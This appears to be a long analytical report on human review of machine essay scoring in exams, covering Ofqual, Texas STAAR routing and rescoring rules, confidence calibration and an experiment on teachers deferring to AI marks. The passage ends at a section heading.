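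A testing body also cannot rely on the engine to identify which scores need human review. A language model's built-in measure of confidence reflects how likely a word is to come next in the text, not how likely a score is to be right. An engine can assign a wrong score with high confidence, and an independent reader is most useful in those cases.

Against this, reviewers also make mistakes, and some of their changes turn a right score into a wrong one. Let p be the share of scores that the engine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct scores that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of wrong scores only if

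p × c > (1 − p) × s

A hypothetical reviewer corrects 60 percent of a scoring engine's errors and makes 2 percent of its correct scores wrong. If the engine gets 50 of 1,000 essays wrong, the reviewer corrects 30 and adds 19 new errors, leaving 39 wrong. If a better engine gets 20 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 12 and adds about 20, leaving 28 wrong. The break-even engine error rate is s / (c + s), where c is the share of errors corrected and s is the share of correct scores made wrong. For this reviewer it is about 3.2 percent, and below that rate the reviewer adds more errors than they correct.

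Reviewers may also become less careful as the scoring engine improves. Williamson cites Graydon and Lehman's warning that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it. The risk is greatest when most of what they check is correct and the process lets them skip the thinking that the original task required. By this reasoning, better engines weaken the case for checking every score.

There is good reason for people to keep reading a sample of answers even when the individual corrections no longer justify the effort. A reader who spots a repeated error may help to correct it in thousands of other essays. Weighing the effort against individual corrections leaves out this benefit because it counts each error only once.

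### Answering for the score

Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, argues in *Ofqual boss* (2026) that even a technically perfect marking system would fail if people did not know "who is responsible when something goes wrong". A student can lose a university place because of a mark, and can reasonably expect somebody to defend the mark or correct it. A scoring engine cannot take responsibility for doing either.

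The legal scholar Tjong Tjin Tai, cited by Williamson, holds that AI is the real decision-maker whenever its output takes effect automatically, including when an employee approves it without question, perhaps on the employer's instructions. On this view, a person who signs off on a score takes responsibility for it only if they can disagree with the engine and their disagreement can affect the result.

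One reply is that organisations can answer for decisions that no individual employee made. Texas began using engines to score most written answers on its state test, STAAR, in December 2023. School districts sued in 2024, arguing among other things that this undermined the test's validity. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the state defended its scoring with expert witnesses and won in July 2025. Districts had argued that many scores rose when people rescored the answers. Chief Justice Scott Brister was not persuaded, because a changed score shows only that the engine and a person scored the answer differently, not which score was right.

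The state had answered for its system as a whole. But a student whose essay was scored wrongly needs an answer about that essay, and evidence that the engine works well on average doesn't provide one. Someone has to read the essay, though they could do so after a complaint instead of before the first result. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason for human review on request than for human scoring of every essay. Williamson notes a continuing debate over whether people should review all automated decisions or only the contested ones.

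Another reply is that human examiners cannot fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to an "unrealistically high standard", because human reasoning is opaque too. According to Williamson, the philosopher Maclure objects that this compares a machine with an isolated individual. Judges have biases, but courts have procedures designed to neutralise them. Exam boards likewise train examiners, monitor them and let students challenge the results.

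Maclure's point counts less against engines than it first appears to, because a testing body can also monitor an engine and allow appeals against its scores. A related objection from Adams is harder to answer. People understand one another's decisions partly through shared social norms, even when nobody can describe how the decider reached them. If an examiner decides that an essay "generally" conveys its ideas but does not do so "clearly", a colleague can reread it and see what the examiner probably had in mind. A colleague can also judge whether an engine's score is reasonable, but has no comparable grounds for inferring why the engine gave it.

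### The mark as an expert's judgement

Some defenders of human marking hold that a machine can produce only a number that resembles a mark. In a 2020 article that Williamson discusses, Hinchcliffe describes academic judgement as one mind's assessment of what another has produced. On his account, something without concepts could not exercise it. The idea of academic judgement also limits what students at UK universities can appeal against. Other writers distinguish *reckoning*, which resembles calculation, from *judgement*, which involves deliberation, and classify what current AI does as reckoning.

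The best argument for involving a person, even if an engine would always give the same number, comes from Baird and Black's account of England's exams, which Williamson also uses. These exams test how well students have learned a curriculum, and the marks don't rest on a worked-out theory of an underlying ability. Examiners award them according to values that come from their discipline, their understanding of how students learn it, and the wider culture. A high mark in history therefore means that people who uphold the standards of the subject have judged the work to be good. An engine can only predict that judgment, even if its predictions are always right.

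One practical reason to involve a person is that examiners' ideas of a good answer can change as a subject changes. An engine trained on marks from 2026 would keep applying 2026 standards until somebody retrained it, which would require new human marks. Widespread use of such engines could therefore stop standards from developing as they were meant to.

Still, experts can exercise their judgement before scoring, as they do with multiple-choice tests. Bennett proposed in 2004 that experts should design a test and its engine together. They would define good performance, choose the features that count as evidence of it, and decide whether each should raise or lower the score. Human judgement would then govern the score, even though no person had read the essay. Williamson adds that the established frameworks for evaluating automated scoring require evidence that supports the way people use the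 results, but do not require an engine to understand language or work as people do.

Ofqual's definition of an assessor cannot settle the disagreement either. AI marking breaks the current rules because of this definition, but Ofqual could change it and would need other reasons for keeping it. The philosophical premise is also open to dispute. Williamson acknowledges a long-running debate about whether a system that modelled understanding perfectly would itself understand.

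The argument for involving a person is most convincing for a literature essay, where an examiner mostly weighs the work against the values of the subject. It is weaker for a test of English as a foreign language, which is meant to measure an ability that exists independently of what examiners value, and it has little force for a one-word science answer. The amount of human judgement a mark needs therefore depends more on the kind of test than on the quality of the scoring engine.

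### What candidates expect

Bauckham describes an implied social contract in which students submit to standardised exams on the promise that the results will have value in education and employment. That value, like a currency's, depends on public confidence. If employers and universities stopped trusting a qualification, it would be worth less to everyone who held it, even if the marks were accurate.

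Students also have what Nisbet and Shaw call "legitimate expectations", which can come from an explicit promise or from established practice. According to Williamson, these expectations in England include marking by experts who understand both the work and the criteria. Williamson recalls the strong reactions during the pandemic, when algorithms and teachers' assessments replaced exams. The working paper also takes up Bennett and Zhang's question of how it affects people's writing to know that their audience cannot understand or react to it.

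However, expectations based on practice can change when the practice changes. People who book a test that openly uses a scoring engine have no reason to expect a human examiner, and a school system could give students several years' notice before switching. The expectation of a human marker is therefore a strong objection to a sudden or secret switch, but a much weaker objection to a gradual, public one. Human marking does not guarantee confidence either, as shown by the headlines about one grade in four being wrong.

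Texas provides some evidence of how automated scoring loses people's trust. The state introduced its scoring engines quietly. For two years running, more than a third of the answers or tests that Dallas sent for human rescoring came back with higher scores. "It has an impact on trust in the system," the Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, told The Dallas Morning News. She did not necessarily want the engines removed, but she asked for changes that would give families and districts confidence in them. Districts choose which tests to send back, so these figures are not an error rate for the state, but that understandably does little to reassure a superintendent who sees so many scores raised.

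Direct evidence of what students and the public want is thin. In 2024, Ofqual planned research into how students, teachers, parents and the wider public view AI in the design, delivery and marking of qualifications. The research Williamson cites on public attitudes is about AI in general, and does not establish whether a student would prefer a scoring engine to a tired examiner. It found that people's views depend on the specific use, how trustworthy and useful the system seems, and what kind of risk it brings.

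Survey answers would depend heavily on the wording of the question. "Would you like a trained examiner to mark your exam?" is easy to answer because it mentions no drawbacks. A more informative question would offer realistic alternatives, such as an engine's score in a week with a free human review on request, or an examiner's score in two months with a fee for a review. It would also have to give the error rates of both.

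Unions in New Zealand have taken up the issue. The Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* covers a union's warning about the risks of AI marking. Using an engine to check examiners' marks, the kind of use Ofqual supports, would still be consistent with that slogan. The Tertiary Education Union's *TEU Auckland university members claim for AI protections in bargaining* (2026) reports that University of Auckland staff were seeking protections over AI in negotiations for a new collective agreement. They want agreed principles and a part in designing any AI system the university introduces.

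Leon Salter, a lecturer on the union's branch committee, said students feel they are "not getting value for money" if AI designs and marks a course. This is his account of student opinion, given during a negotiation that also concerns lecturers' jobs. The union surveyed its own members, not students, and their complaints were mainly about planning and consultation. Salter's point also applies better to a university course than to a national exam, because a student who pays for teaching is partly paying for a teacher's attention to their work, whereas an exam candidate mainly needs a correct and credible result.

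### Keeping enough experts

If engines do most of the scoring, fewer people will learn to score, which worries Williamson for two reasons. First, many of England's examiners are teachers who mark for a few weeks a year and take what they learn back to their classrooms. Second, if an engine failed in the middle of the marking season, an exam board without enough experienced examiners would struggle to replace it before results were due.

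A better engine makes this problem worse because it gives a board less reason to employ examiners at all. The loss of expertise would be slow and hard to see. In the first year after a switch, the board could still call on people with decades of practice, so an early trial would make human backup look more dependable than it would be ten years later. The board would still need experienced examiners to produce training data for new engines, investigate suspicious patterns and hear appeals.

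To keep teachers in practice, an exam board could pay them to score tests even when it doesn't need their scores. Williamson doubts that this would last, because professional development is easier to cut than work on which this summer's results depend. The board could also have people score a fixed share of the tests, but that would be hard to justify to the students concerned if the examiners were less accurate than the engine. Having examiners score a sample independently, with their scores counting only if they reveal a problem, would keep them in practice without disadvantaging those students. However, it would keep far fewer people in practice than full human marking does.

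### The case for leaving more to engines

Requiring human judgement also has drawbacks, some of which affect students. The e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include exam boards and technology companies, makes this case in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*. Examiners get tired, they are inconsistent, and their standards drift over a marking period, which is why exam boards use double marking, moderation and statistical checks. The association therefore argues that people should judge AI by whether it makes the whole process more accurate, consistent and fair, and should not expect it to be perfect.

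Ofqual's rules lend this some support, since they require boards to apply marking criteria consistently whoever the assessor is, a standard that human marking of essays often fails to meet. A student whose script reaches a harsh examiner late in the evening has a real grievance, even if the examiner understood every sentence. An engine that always gives the same script the same score would remove this variation, but it could introduce a consistent error instead.

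The association's evidence is weaker than its argument. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 percent of the time, across tens of thousands of responses, and referred uncertain cases to people. That figure means little without knowing the type of question and the range of marks. An engine could easily reach 91 percent on one-mark answers, but on long essays that would be extraordinary. The example also came from the association's awards programme, which celebrates successful projects. Even so, the association calls human oversight "fundamental". It disagrees with more cautious commentators mainly about whether the need for oversight is "a reason to avoid innovation".

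Speed matters to students as well. Williamson accepts that AI could deliver results sooner, and New Jersey officials gave extensive hand scoring as one reason their 2026 results were late. A student who gets a result in May can arrange a retest or an appeal before the school year ends, while a slower and slightly more accurate result might arrive too late for either.

Having people score every essay also costs more. Texas redesigned its test to include essays at every grade level, which greatly increased the amount of scoring. Officials estimated that using people alone would take four to five times as many scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to The Dallas Morning News. Students took more than 3 million reading tests in the 2024–25 school year, so this comes to less than $7 a test. Whether that is expensive depends on what the state would otherwise do with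 the money. If the state would realistically drop the essays and ask more multiple-choice questions rather than pay for human scorers, students may be better off writing essays that an engine scores.

The savings estimate came from the agency that had chosen the engines, and savings elsewhere could be much smaller. Casabianca and colleagues, cited by Williamson, point out that a general model can produce a score with little effort, but gathering evidence to justify using it is slow and costly. Schneider and colleagues recommend checking an engine for short answers against human marks on every new exam, and admit that this "significantly reduces the benefits". A language test that sets similar tasks all year can spread the cost of these checks over many candidates, but England's exam boards would have to repeat much of the checking each session because they set new papers.

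## Where in the scoring process can a person be placed?

The cost of human involvement and the test-takers it protects depend on which answers people read and whether the scores they give count. There are six basic designs, and some testing programmes combine several.

| Design | Who sets the reported score? | What share of answers does a person read? | Which errors tend to get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
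| Human scoring with a machine check | A person | All | Human errors that the engine's score happens to support |
| Independent human and machine scores | A rule that combines them, or a third reader if they differ | All | Errors that the person and the engine share |
| Machine scoring with a read-behind sample | The engine, for most answers | A sample, such as 10 percent | Most isolated errors |
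| Routing of doubtful answers | A person for the routed answers, the engine for the rest | Often about 25 percent | Wrong scores in which the engine has high confidence |
| Rescoring near a cut score | The rescorer for results near the cut, the first scorer for the rest | Depends on how many results fall near a cut | Wrong scores outside the rescored band |
| Human monitoring of statistics | The engine | None | Any that leave the overall figures looking normal |

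A human in the loop helps decide individual scores and can change them. By that definition, a programme where people only monitor statistics has no human in the loop, and one where people review a 10 percent sample of answers has a human in the loop only for those answers.

### Designs in which a person reads every answer

The most cautious design uses a scoring engine only to check a human examiner's score. The examiner scores the answer as usual, the engine scores it separately, and a senior examiner rereads it if the two scores differ by more than a set amount. The engine cannot change a score. Ofqual supports this kind of use.

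England's exam boards already test their examiners with seeds, which are scripts with pre-agreed marks, but these show only how an examiner is marking in general. A machine can check every candidate's script, and might reveal that a normally reliable examiner skipped a page or typed 12 instead of 21.

The check works badly if the engine bunches its marks in the middle, as general models did in the studies of university essays. Suppose an engine gives almost every essay about 66 out of 100, and a gap of more than 10 marks triggers a second look. An outstanding essay that an examiner rightly marks at 80 would get a second look, but the same essay wrongly marked at 62 would not, because the engine's 66 appears to confirm the mark. Senior examiners would then recheck correct high marks and miss the candidate whose mark was too low.

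In the second design, the engine's score counts along with a person's. Massachusetts gives each essay in its grade 10 English test one score from the engine and one from a person, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a guide from the state's education department (DESE). But two people score written answers in high school mathematics and science. The guide does not explain how the state combines the two essay scores or what happens when they disagree. New Jersey's earlier system, described above, brought in a second person when the scores were far apart.

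The person's score is independent of the engine's only if the person scores the essay before seeing the engine's score. Otherwise, the engine's score can pull the person's toward it, an effect called anchoring. Even when the scores are independent, a third reader sees only the essays on which the first two scores differ, so errors that the person and the engine share go unnoticed.

In an invented example, human scorers get 10,000 of 100,000 essays wrong and an engine gets 8,000 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about 800 essays and exactly one is wrong on about 16,400. A third reader who reviews every disagreement will see all 16,400. But the engine may have learned the scorers' habits from its training data. If it makes the same mistake as the human scorers on 4,000 essays, exactly one of them is wrong on only 10,000. Agreement is higher and third readers have less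 work, but 4,000 wrong scores are reported because the human and engine scores match.

Most programmes also tolerate small differences between scores, since sending every one to a third reader would be expensive. If two scores are one point apart and one of them is right, their average is half a point off. That error is harmless for most students but can decide the outcome for someone at a cut score.

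This design saves less human work than its name might suggest. In the example with unrelated errors, people do at least 116,400 readings, compared with 200,000 if two people score every essay. A programme that previously used one scorer per essay would need more people.

### Reading a sample

Massachusetts reverses the order for essays in grades 3 to 8. The engine scores the essays first, and trained scorers then score a sample of 10 percent again, which is called a read-behind. A person scores any essay the engine cannot. The engine alone therefore determines the essay score of roughly nine students in ten.

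If the engine gets 8,000 of 100,000 essays wrong and people read a random 10,000, they can expect to encounter 800 of the errors, while 7,200 stay in essays that nobody reads. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to correct individual scores but a very good way to measure the engine's error rate. If the readers recognise every error, their estimate of that rate would normally fall between about 7.5 and 8.5 percent.

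A read-behind can also expose a repeated fault, like the one in Massachusetts in 2025, but only if someone looks for a pattern. Suppose the engine scores all 200 essays with an unusual layout too low. About 20 of them are in the sample, mixed with hundreds of ordinary disagreements and divided among many scorers. The fault adds only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate, so a supervisor who watches that figure will probably miss it. A supervisor who reads the disputed essays side by side may notice the layout, and people can then rescore the other 180.

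Small groups need more than their proportional share of the sample that people read. If 500 test-takers write in braille or use dictation software, a 10 percent sample includes about 50 of them, too few to reliably tell an 8 percent error rate from a 15 percent one. The testing body could have people read the responses of all 500 at little extra cost.

### How Texas routes answers

Routing means sending some answers to a human scorer by rule. The Texas Education Agency published the rules for its state test, STAAR, in *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The process starts with a trial of each question. People score the trial answers, and developers train the scoring engine to imitate the human scores. The Texas Tribune (2024) put the number of trial answers at 3,000, each with two rounds of human scoring. Before using the engine on a question, the agency tests it on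 answers not used in training. The engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and its scores must have a similar distribution to theirs.

During live scoring, the engine scores every answer written in English. At least 25 percent of the answers in each grade and subject then go to trained human scorers, whose score becomes the official one. They get three groups of answers:

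- **Unusual answers.** The engine attaches a "condition code" to an answer that is blank, very short, in another language, mostly repeated text or mostly copied from the exam material. Codes also cover vocabulary that the engine did not meet in training and wording typical of off-topic answers.
- **Low-confidence answers.** For each score, the engine calculates how likely it is to match the score a person would give. Answers with low values often lie on the border between two score points.
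- **A random sample.** These answers let the agency compare human and machine scores on ordinary work.

The agency checks both sets of scores every day. On the Spanish version, however, people score all of the students' written answers.

The design greatly reduced the number of scorers Texas needed. The state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, The Texas Tribune reported. It also has respectable evidence of the engine's accuracy. When staff ran answers from spring 2023 through the engine, its scores exactly matched a human's at least as often as a second human's did, according to Education Service Center Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024). Agreement should be even higher on the answers that people never read, since the system sends many of the difficult ones to human scorers.

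### What confidence can find

Many engines calculate a probability for each possible score. One essay might have a 90 percent chance of deserving a 2. Another might have a 48 percent chance of deserving a 2 and a 45 percent chance of a 3. Both get a 2, but the software can send the second essay to a person. An engine built on regression can use the distance from a rounding boundary instead. Predictions of 3.1 and 3.48 both round to 3, but 3.48 is much closer to the 3.5 boundary.

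Both methods can miss a wrong score that is far from any border between score points. The essay padded with repeated paragraphs has a predicted score of 4.8 on a scale that stops at 4, which looks like a very safe top mark. The Texas code for repeated text might catch that essay. But condition codes cover only the kinds of failure that developers anticipated, and confidence covers ordinary borderline cases, so an essay that causes a new kind of scoring error can pass both checks.

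Routing the essays with the lowest machine confidence to human readers can reach more errors than random selection for the same money. In the same example of 100,000 essays with 8,000 wrong scores, 25,000 human readings chosen at random would reach about 2,000 errors. If 60 percent of the errors are in the 25,000 essays with the lowest confidence, reading those instead would reach 4,800 errors and leave 3,200 unread.

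A reviewer who sees a wrong score may not correct it. The table uses the hypothetical reviewer from the previous section, who corrects 60 percent of wrong scores and changes 2 percent of correct scores to wrong ones.

| | Random quarter | Least certain quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores a person reads | 2,000 | 4,800 |
| Wrong scores nobody reads | 6,000 | 3,200 |
| Wrong scores corrected | 1,200 | 2,880 |
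| Correct scores spoiled | 460 | 404 |
| Wrong scores at the end | 7,260 | 5,524 |

Routing is clearly better, but the number of wrong scores at the end is still more than two-thirds of the number at the start. The table probably overstates the benefit, because borderline essays are hard for people to score as well. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports that human scorers had assigned 42 percent of the reading scores that Texas raised on request that spring, although they review only about a quarter of the answers. Districts choose which scores to challenge, so this does not prove that people score worse than the engine. It does mean that many students had a score that a second person would raise, even though a person had already reviewed their answers.

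A programme also needs people to read some essays chosen at random, even though this finds fewer errors. If people read only the least certain quarter, nobody can tell whether the remaining 75,000 essays contain 3,200 wrong scores or 10,000. The error rate in the least certain quarter can't be applied to the rest, because 19 percent of its scores are wrong, compared with 4 percent of the others. Reading about 1,500 of the remaining essays, chosen at random, would be enough to estimate their error rate to within roughly one percentage point.

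After spring 2024, the Texas Education Agency considered changes to its routing that might have left it short of the 25 percent quota for human scoring. It could fill the gap by raising the confidence threshold, which would catch more errors, or by enlarging the random sample, which would better measure the engine's performance. Staff also use the new human scores to reprogram the engine during the testing period, so some answers that the original version routes to people for low confidence may no longer fall below the threshold after the update. In the same review, the agency considered having the final version do the routing, and getting human scores back sooner so that staff could update the engine earlier.

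### Why confidence must be calibrated

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the engine is right. Among all the scores with a confidence of 90 percent, 90 percent should be correct. A testing body can then estimate the number of errors it leaves unread:

expected unread errors = Σ (1 − cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the engine's confidence in its score for answer i, from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all the answers that no person reads. In the example, a calibrated engine would have an average confidence of about 0.957 in the 75,000 unread scores, and the formula would correctly give about 3,200 errors. If the engine were overconfident and averaged 0.99, the testing body would expect only 750 errors.

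The harm from an overconfident engine depends on how answers are routed to people. If people always read the least certain quarter, only the ranking matters, so an engine that overstates every confidence by the same amount still sends them the same answers. If people read every answer below a fixed threshold, such as 90 percent confidence, overconfidence reduces how many they see. A quota like the one in Texas therefore gives some protection against a badly calibrated engine.

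Neither rule helps if the errors are spread unevenly across groups of students. An engine may be calibrated on average but overconfident when it scores English learners, so their wrong scores would reach a person less often than other students' wrong scores. Calibration also depends on the standard used to measure it. The Texas confidence values estimate agreement with a human scorer, so an engine that reproduces the scorers' prejudices can still count as perfectly calibrated.

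Language models make this harder because their built-in confidence measures how likely the next word is, not how accurate the score is. A testing body could instead ask the model how sure it is, but the answer is also generated text and needs to be checked against real results, like any other measure.

Another option is to have the model score the essay several times and treat variation in the marks as a sign of doubt. This would probably find few errors, because the models in OpRaise's study mostly repeated their own marks, which often differed from the examiners'. Comparing marks from different models would help only somewhat more, since the models also tended to agree with one another.

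A testing body can repair poor calibration if it has enough human scores. It groups answers by the engine's stated confidence, finds how often the scores in each group were right, and replaces the stated confidence with that percentage. If only 85 percent of scores stated at 95 percent confidence are right, it treats 95 percent as 85 percent. Like other checks on an engine, this is most practical for a test that reuses similar tasks, and the testing body must repeat it whenever the model changes.

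### A second reading near the cut score

Routing by confidence sends human scorers the answers whose scores are most doubtful. This doesn't quite match what a Texas Education Agency spokesperson told Menchaca, that the state's hybrid system applies human judgement "where it matters most". A doubtful essay score can decide the result of a student who is one point below a cut score, but it makes no difference to the performance level of a student who is 15 points from the nearest one.

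The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 8* (House Bill 8), passed in September 2025, addresses this second kind of case. From the 2027–28 school year, the agency must automatically rescore the writing part of a student's reading and language test, at no cost to the school district, if one more point on it would lift the student to the next performance level. The rule applies to every level, so it covers a student just short of the top level as well as one just short of passing.

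The Act does not require a person to do the rescoring or settle what happens if the second score is lower. In practice people do it, as the term "hand-rescored" in the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* indicates. ECR (extended constructed response) is the agency's name for an essay.

The agency started early, with the tests of December 2025, which included the high school English tests then required for graduation. Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts that their first data files, due on January 15, would have incomplete scores for students whose English essays had gone for rescoring, and that complete files would follow on January 23. Each district also received a one-time report of the old and new essay scores. No statewide total appears to be public, so it is unclear how many students moved up a level. The widely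 reported figures on raised scores are for rescoring that districts requested.

An automatic rule has an advantage over a right to request rescoring because the student does not need an attentive parent or a district with money to spend. But this rule never examines results just above a cut, so it can correct only errors that put a student just below one.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 students, 1,000 are one point below the passing score, and 100 of them deserved to pass. The other 1,000 are exactly at the passing score, and 100 of them deserved to fail. Before any rescoring, 200 students have the wrong result, but the errors cancel, so the overall pass rate is right. Perfect rescoring under the Texas rule raises the first 100 and leaves the second 100 where they are. This halves the number of wrong results, but 100 too many students now pass. If the rescorers also give an undeserved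 point to 5 percent of the 900 students who rightly fell short, 45 more will pass by mistake.

New Jersey's rule, which gives an extra reading to some essays near the cut, can likewise only raise scores, because it applies only to essays with the lowest possible score.

There is a good argument for the imbalance in a school test, because wrongly denying a diploma seriously harms the student, while wrongly awarding one usually does little harm. For a licence to fly or to practise medicine, a wrong pass can do more harm than a wrong fail, so a testing body might reasonably review the scores just above the cut first. Texas also uses its test results to rate schools, and an upward bias is harder to justify there. Reviewing scores on both sides of the cut before releasing any results would remove the bias without taking away a pass that a student had already been told about, but it would require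 roughly twice as many readings.

The band around the cut score is also narrow. A student two points short gets no automatic rescoring, even if the engine misjudged the essay by two points. The rule will allow for a larger misjudgement of the writing when the essay's scale changes. At present, two scorers each give an essay up to 5 points and the state adds their scores, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Grade 6 Reading Language Arts Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2026). The agency's *House Bill 8 Assessment Updates* says the maximum will fall from 10 to 6, so one point will be a sixth of the essay's marks instead of a tenth.

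The new test also leaves more time for human scoring. It drops the short written answers and keeps a single essay, which students will write in the first half of April before taking the rest of the test in May. The Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives scoring time as the reason for the early date. Staff still cannot identify students who are one point short until they have the May results, and the Act normally requires results within two business days of the end of testing. That deadline is subject to the rescoring rule.

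With enough time, a programme could combine the two ideas and rank answers by how likely a human reading is to change the result:

chance of a changed result = chance that the score is wrong × chance that the right score would change the result

Human reviewers could start with the essays where a correction is most likely to move the student across a cut score. An essay with a 40 percent chance of a wrong score would then come last if the student is far from every cut, well behind an essay with a 5 percent chance where any correction would cross one. This ranking still depends on well-calibrated confidence estimates, and it would neglect students far from a cut, whose exact scores may matter for a scholarship or simply to them.

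### Watching the statistics

In the design with the least human work, the engine does all the reading. Williamson describes experts monitoring the statistics of the engine's scores without marking individual answers. They might compare the average score, the spread and the share of zeros with those of earlier years, other questions or different groups of students. If a figure looks wrong, they can stop the release of results and investigate.

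Large faults should show up in the average score. If an update makes an engine give every essay on one question a point less, the average for that question falls by a point. Normal differences between one year's students and the next hide smaller faults. An engine that wrongly takes two points from 500 of 100,000 essays lowers the average by only 0.01. Errors in opposite directions can leave the average unchanged, even if all the students who lose points belong to one group.

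Monitoring is much more informative when people also score a random sample of answers. Supervisors can then compare human and machine scores on the same answers, as Texas does daily. A real change in the students' writing will affect both sets of scores. With machine scores alone, supervisors can see that something has changed but often can't tell what.

Texas had a dispute of this kind after its engine first scored live tests, in December 2023. Menchaca recounts that the number of students with zeros on writing questions rose sharply, and critics suspected the engine. Officials pointed to other causes, including the large number of students retaking the test. Either explanation could account for the rise, so somebody has to read the essays to decide between them. A programme that relied on statistics alone would first have to find and train people to do that.

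## Do human reviewers correct a machine's wrong score?

Human review of machine scores depends on reviewers changing the scores that are wrong. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece to test whether they do this. Their paper, *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, was published in PNAS Nexus in June.

### A wrong mark with two labels

Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, the mark of 5 out of 10 it had supposedly received, and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. In one version, four were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to read that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the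 work deserved.

The main outcome was the gap between the teacher's mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 (too generous) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

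Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* repeats the headline result that the AI label made the gap 22 percent larger when the mark was too harsh. That figure is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by 1.38. The adjustment accounts for differences between the teachers, such as subject, county, age and usual leniency. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 percent. Both differences are a fraction of a mark out of ten and would matter mainly to a student close to a cut score.

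The label had no statistically significant effect for generous marks, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. An analysis that combined both versions provides better evidence for the asymmetry, because it found that the label's effect differed significantly between them.

The label also matters less than how much of the error teachers left in place under both labels. On average, they left about half of the harsh error and more than 60 percent of the generous one, even though they had a list that practically gave them the answer.

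### Why the label might matter

After entering their mark, teachers rated the grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues conclude that a harsh mark made the AI seem competent, so teachers were more willing to let it stand. In their analysis, perceived ability accounts for 0.22 of the 0.30 points and perceived responsibility for 0.14. (They estimated each separately, so the two overlap.)

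This explanation is less certain than the main result. On average, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, though the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after marking, so a teacher who had just left the 5 in place had a reason to think well of whoever gave it. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

The experiment has other limits. No student's result depended on it, and the incentive for taking part was a €0.50 donation to charity. Each teacher reviewed only one script, so the experiment did not test how attention changes over a day of reviewing. The fair mark was also far easier to work out than the right score for an essay. Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could make reviewers either rely more on the machine or judge more independently.

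The published study differs from its preregistered plan. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024) describes a plan for 600 teachers in two groups, with how close teachers stayed to the first grader's mark as the main outcome. The published study used a larger sample, which is an improvement, and its outcome is closely related to the planned one. But the plan does not mention comparing harsh marks with generous ones, so preregistration adds little support for the asymmetry between them.

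### Anchoring, deference and distrust

Anchoring, the pull of a score that the reviewer can already see, can happen whoever gave the score. A simple model of it is

reviewed mark = own mark + w × (suggested mark − own mark)

Here w is the weight the reviewer gives to the suggestion, from 0 (ignores it) to 1 (copies it). If the Greek teachers would all have given the better script an 8 without a suggestion, the average gaps imply a w of about 0.46 for a colleague's mark and 0.53 for an AI's. On that assumption, most of the effect came from seeing any mark at all, and the AI label added a little. The experiment could not test the assumption because every group saw a suggestion.

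Automation bias is the extra weight that people give to advice because it comes from a machine. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem, such as an off-topic essay, because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows the machine despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, a teacher might confirm a score of 5 for work with four right answers out of five.

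People can also give a machine too little weight. A 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Goulas and colleagues, found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions and found that their average performance did not improve. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although a doctor and an AI that examine the same patient will often be right or wrong for the same reasons. An examiner could likewise treat a matching score from an engine trained on human scores as independent evidence.

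It is hard to predict whether reviewers will anchor on a machine's score, defer to it or distrust it. They may anchor on the score whenever they can see it. They seem more likely to defer when the machine looks competent and they have no clear standard to check it against. The AI label had its largest effect, 0.53 points, among humanities teachers, which fits this idea, although the differences between groups of teachers are uncertain. People are more likely to distrust the machine after they have seen it fail.

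People's stated views on AI are a poor guide to whether they will correct its scores. The Greek teachers were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade and doubted that it was ethical, yet they deferred to its harsh marks. A testing body therefore cannot assume that examiners who are sceptical of AI will check its scores carefully.

### Checking a score and producing one

Unlike someone scoring an essay from scratch, a reviewer can approve a machine's score without reading the essay or comparing it with the rubric. Williamson warns that when people review every machine mark, they may anchor on the marks or approve them uncritically.

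Williamson also points out that such a system brings no gain in efficiency. If an examiner needs six minutes per essay, half of it for reading, scoring 100,000 essays takes 10,000 hours. Reading every essay properly before approving its score takes at least 5,000 hours, and close to 10,000 if reviewers also work out their own scores. Williamson adds that another marker should look at any disagreement, which takes more time. If reviewers average one minute per essay, the work takes under 1,700 hours, but they cannot have read the essays properly, and most of the time saved comes from the reading they skipped.

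Full review can still be worthwhile for a testing body that is willing to pay for better scores, but it makes little sense as a way to save money while keeping a human safeguard.

### Green's critique of human oversight

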